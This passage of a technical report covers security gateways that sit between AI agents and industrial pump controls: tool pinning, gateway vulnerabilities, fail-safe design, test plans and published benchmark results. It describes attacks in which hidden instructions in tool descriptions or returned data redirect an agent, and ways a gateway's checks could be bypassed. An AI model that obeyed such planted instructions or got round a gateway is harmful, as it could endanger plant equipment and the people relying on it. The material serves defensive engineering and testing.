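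Signing also proves who approved the tool. A reviewer signs the tool's definition with a private key, and any gateway with the matching public key can verify the signature. This suits a company with many plants, because one team can review a tool for all of them. With a single gateway, a pinned hash provides most of the same protection.

A hash of the definition doesn't cover the program behind it:

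| What changes | Does pinning the definition catch it? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The description gains a hidden instruction | Yes | The same pin |
| The script gains a second attempt in manual mode | No | A pin on the script |
| A library that the script uses changes | No | A pin on every library |
| The publisher changes code on its own server | No | Nothing that the plant can check in advance |

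For write tools, the company should run the tool server itself, from a stored copy pinned to fixed versions. It then has to review each security update and install it deliberately. Neither pinning nor signing makes a bad tool safe. If the first version was already malicious, as Ox Security found for most of the malicious servers it examined, pinning keeps that version in use.

Hou and colleagues go further and propose a registry that admits only verified agents, servers and tools, and requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity. They support the design with examples and a list matching threats to controls, which is weaker evidence than a test against attackers.

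### The gateway as a target

A gateway holds credentials for the systems behind it, so an intruder who takes it over may gain access to all of them. In Booz Allen's test, the SCADA server was similarly valuable because it had live sessions with 14 devices.

On 2 September 2026, IBM disclosed a vulnerability in its ContextForge MCP Gateway and rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. A user with developer rights could obtain cryptographic keys and database credentials from the server and use them to forge administrator tokens. With such a token, an intruder at the pumping stations might be able to approve a new tool or remove a limit. IBM offered no workaround, so customers had to install the new version. They also had to replace the exposed secrets, because an update doesn't invalidate keys that someone has already copied.

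Advisories describe different weaknesses in three other products. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), and GitLab's public database contains *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) and *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package*.

| Product | Type of weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Gateway, up to version 0.27.0 | Exposure to web pages | A malicious page or advertisement could operate the tools behind the gateway |
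| Kuadrant MCP Gateway | Authentication bypass | A caller could skip the session check and choose where the gateway sent a request |
| Envoy AI Gateway | Session takeover | A client could act in another user's session |
| Envoy AI Gateway | Mismatch in reading messages | The gateway and another program could interpret one message differently |

The weakness in MCP Gateway affected only its network modes. It matters particularly to a plant because the attacker needed no account, only a victim whose browser loaded the malicious page. This is another reason to keep web browsing off the machine that hosts the SCADA tools. If a gateway and a tool server read the same message differently, the gateway could approve one command while the server carries out another. These advisories report weaknesses, not attacks on plants, and products that researchers examine closely tend to have more recorded weaknesses.

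As with tool servers, a company can limit the damage by using separate gateways for reading and writing. But two copies of the same product have the same weaknesses, so the writing gateway should also accept connections from fewer computers and have its own administrators.

After a break-in, the company also has to restore the gateway's rules from a trusted copy, because replacing the keys doesn't remove a rule or an account that the intruder added.

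### When the gateway stops working

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends enforcing all the rules at one gateway, but acknowledges that the gateway can become a single point of failure. A gateway that works 99.5% of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. Some outages are planned. To install IBM's update, administrators had to stop the gateway while a program re-encrypted its stored secrets.

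Agents' calls should fail when the gateway is down. If they went straight to the tool servers instead, an attacker could remove every check by crashing the gateway. The proxy in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* closes the connection when it can't interpret a message or reach the PLC. When it refuses a command, it returns an error immediately, so the client doesn't have to wait for a timeout and an agent would have less reason to retry. Rosenthal's gate likewise blocks any proposal it can't simulate, but the simulation never failed in 1,839 proposals, so the runs didn't test this rule.

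A gateway that refuses calls when it fails can still leave an unfinished job unsafe. Suppose an agent starts Pump B in manual mode and plans to stop it about 8 minutes later, when the tank has risen from 7 to 7.5 m. If the gateway fails after 3 minutes, the agent can't send the stop command, and the pump runs until an operator or the hard-wired switch stops it. The tool should therefore start the pump for a set 8 minutes, using a timer in the PLC. More generally, each call should leave the plant in a condition that stays safe if no further call arrives.

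The gateway can fail this way without stopping the plant only if ordinary control doesn't depend on it. The PLCs should keep controlling the tanks, and operators should send their commands from the SCADA screen. If a company also routed operators' commands through the gateway to keep everything in one log, an outage would lock the operators out. Staff should occasionally practise a shift without the agent so they can still do its work.

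*From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes agents that respond to equipment faults, with a safe fallback for when no plan passes the checks. At the pumping stations, the fallback could be to leave both pumps in automatic mode, as long as the main has its own protection.

After a restart, the gateway may have lost its reservations, and operators may have started a pump while it was down. The gateway should discard waiting calls and old approvals, then read the status of both pumps before it accepts another write.

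### How to test a gateway before use

A test should try each kind of failure and specify the right result in advance. For the pumping stations, it could include:

| Test | Right result |
|---|---|
| Request Pump B 20 seconds after Pump A | Gateway refuses, even if Pump A's status still reads "off" |
| Call the SCADA tool server directly from the agent's host | Connection fails |
| Swap the two pump-status tags while Pump A is running | Gateway refuses, because status and flow disagree |
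| Change one word in a tool's description | Gateway hides the tool and refuses calls to it |
| Shut down the gateway while an agent is filling a tank | PLC's timer stops the pump; the SCADA screen still works |
| Send a week's worth of ordinary requests | Gateway allows them |

The last test matters because a gateway that refuses everything would pass most of the others. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways. With an older model, GPT-5.1, one gateway had among the lowest rates of successful attacks, but the agent behind it completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks. The attack rate was low largely because the agent failed at most of what it tried, including the attackers' tasks.

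Testing can start with simulated equipment. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) used it to test tool servers for three industrial protocols, in 870 runs with 2,820 calls. The runs included forbidden writes, invalid values and equipment restarts. All 480 normal runs succeeded, and the tool servers returned a usable error in all 210 runs with a deliberate fault. Scripts rather than a language model made the calls, so the researchers could repeat each test exactly. The write limits applied to a whole tool server, not to individual users.

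The next stage is a real PLC connected to a simulated process, the setup Zhou and colleagues used in PLCBench. A tester who records both the PLC's messages and the process can tell whether the gateway stopped a harmful command or let it through and the process didn't respond. The company should test on a real pump only after this stage, with someone beside the pump who can switch it off.

### What published tests have covered

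Researchers have tested several parts of such a gateway on real or simulated equipment:

| Test | Equipment | What stood between the agent and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim | Real air-handling plant | A list of permitted setpoints and limits on changes |
| Rosenthal | Simulated distillation column | A 30-minute forecast compared with nine limits |
| *OperAItor* (2026) | Simulated chemical plant | A 30-minute forecast or a set of operating rules |
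| *APEXA* (2026) | Motors at a synchrotron, an X-ray research facility | Five fixed checks in the equipment server |
| Xavier and colleagues | Simulated industrial devices | Write limits in the tool servers |

In *OperAItor*, a small model caused fewer plant shutdowns when the system checked its actions against either the forecast or the operating rules than when the system checked only whether it could carry them out. The conditions were favourable because the forecast used a matching copy of the simulated plant, and the simulation paused while the agent and the checks ran. A real plant keeps running, and no model of it is exact. In four scenarios in which a condenser lost its cooling, no single action that the researchers evaluated would have kept the process within its safe limits. A gateway can refuse all of these actions, but a person or a protective system must still deal with the fault.

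*APEXA* reports that no unsafe motor command got through in 200 tests with four leading models. Because the checks are fixed rules, repeating the same command adds little evidence, so the strength of this result depends on how many different dangerous commands the tests included. The checks run inside the equipment server, so an agent that reaches the motors through that server can't avoid them by switching tools.

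The broadest test of MCP gateways, by Zheng and colleagues, drew its main security results from customer management, finance and travel tasks, and involved no industrial equipment. Some gateways showed the agent every tool at once, while others let it search for the tools it needed. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools or in the data they returned succeeded 47.2% of the time when the gateway showed every tool and 30.9% when the agent had to search. Agents completed about the same share of ordinary tasks with both designs.

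Nearly all of this difference came from malicious tools. The two designs performed about the same against instructions hidden in returned data, so showing fewer tools would probably do little against malicious instructions in an alarm comment. The study ran each main test only once, with the gateways in their default settings. It compared how the gateways present tools and did not test how well strict rules for a plant would work.

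None of these tests put a full tool gateway, with user logins, filtered tools and human approval, in front of industrial equipment while an attacker tried to defeat it. Researchers could run such a test with PLCBench by giving its agents the same harmful goals but only a gateway's tools, then repeating the runs with the same tools and no gateway rules. The original PLCBench results would be a misleading baseline, because those agents had no tool servers to handle the protocols for them.
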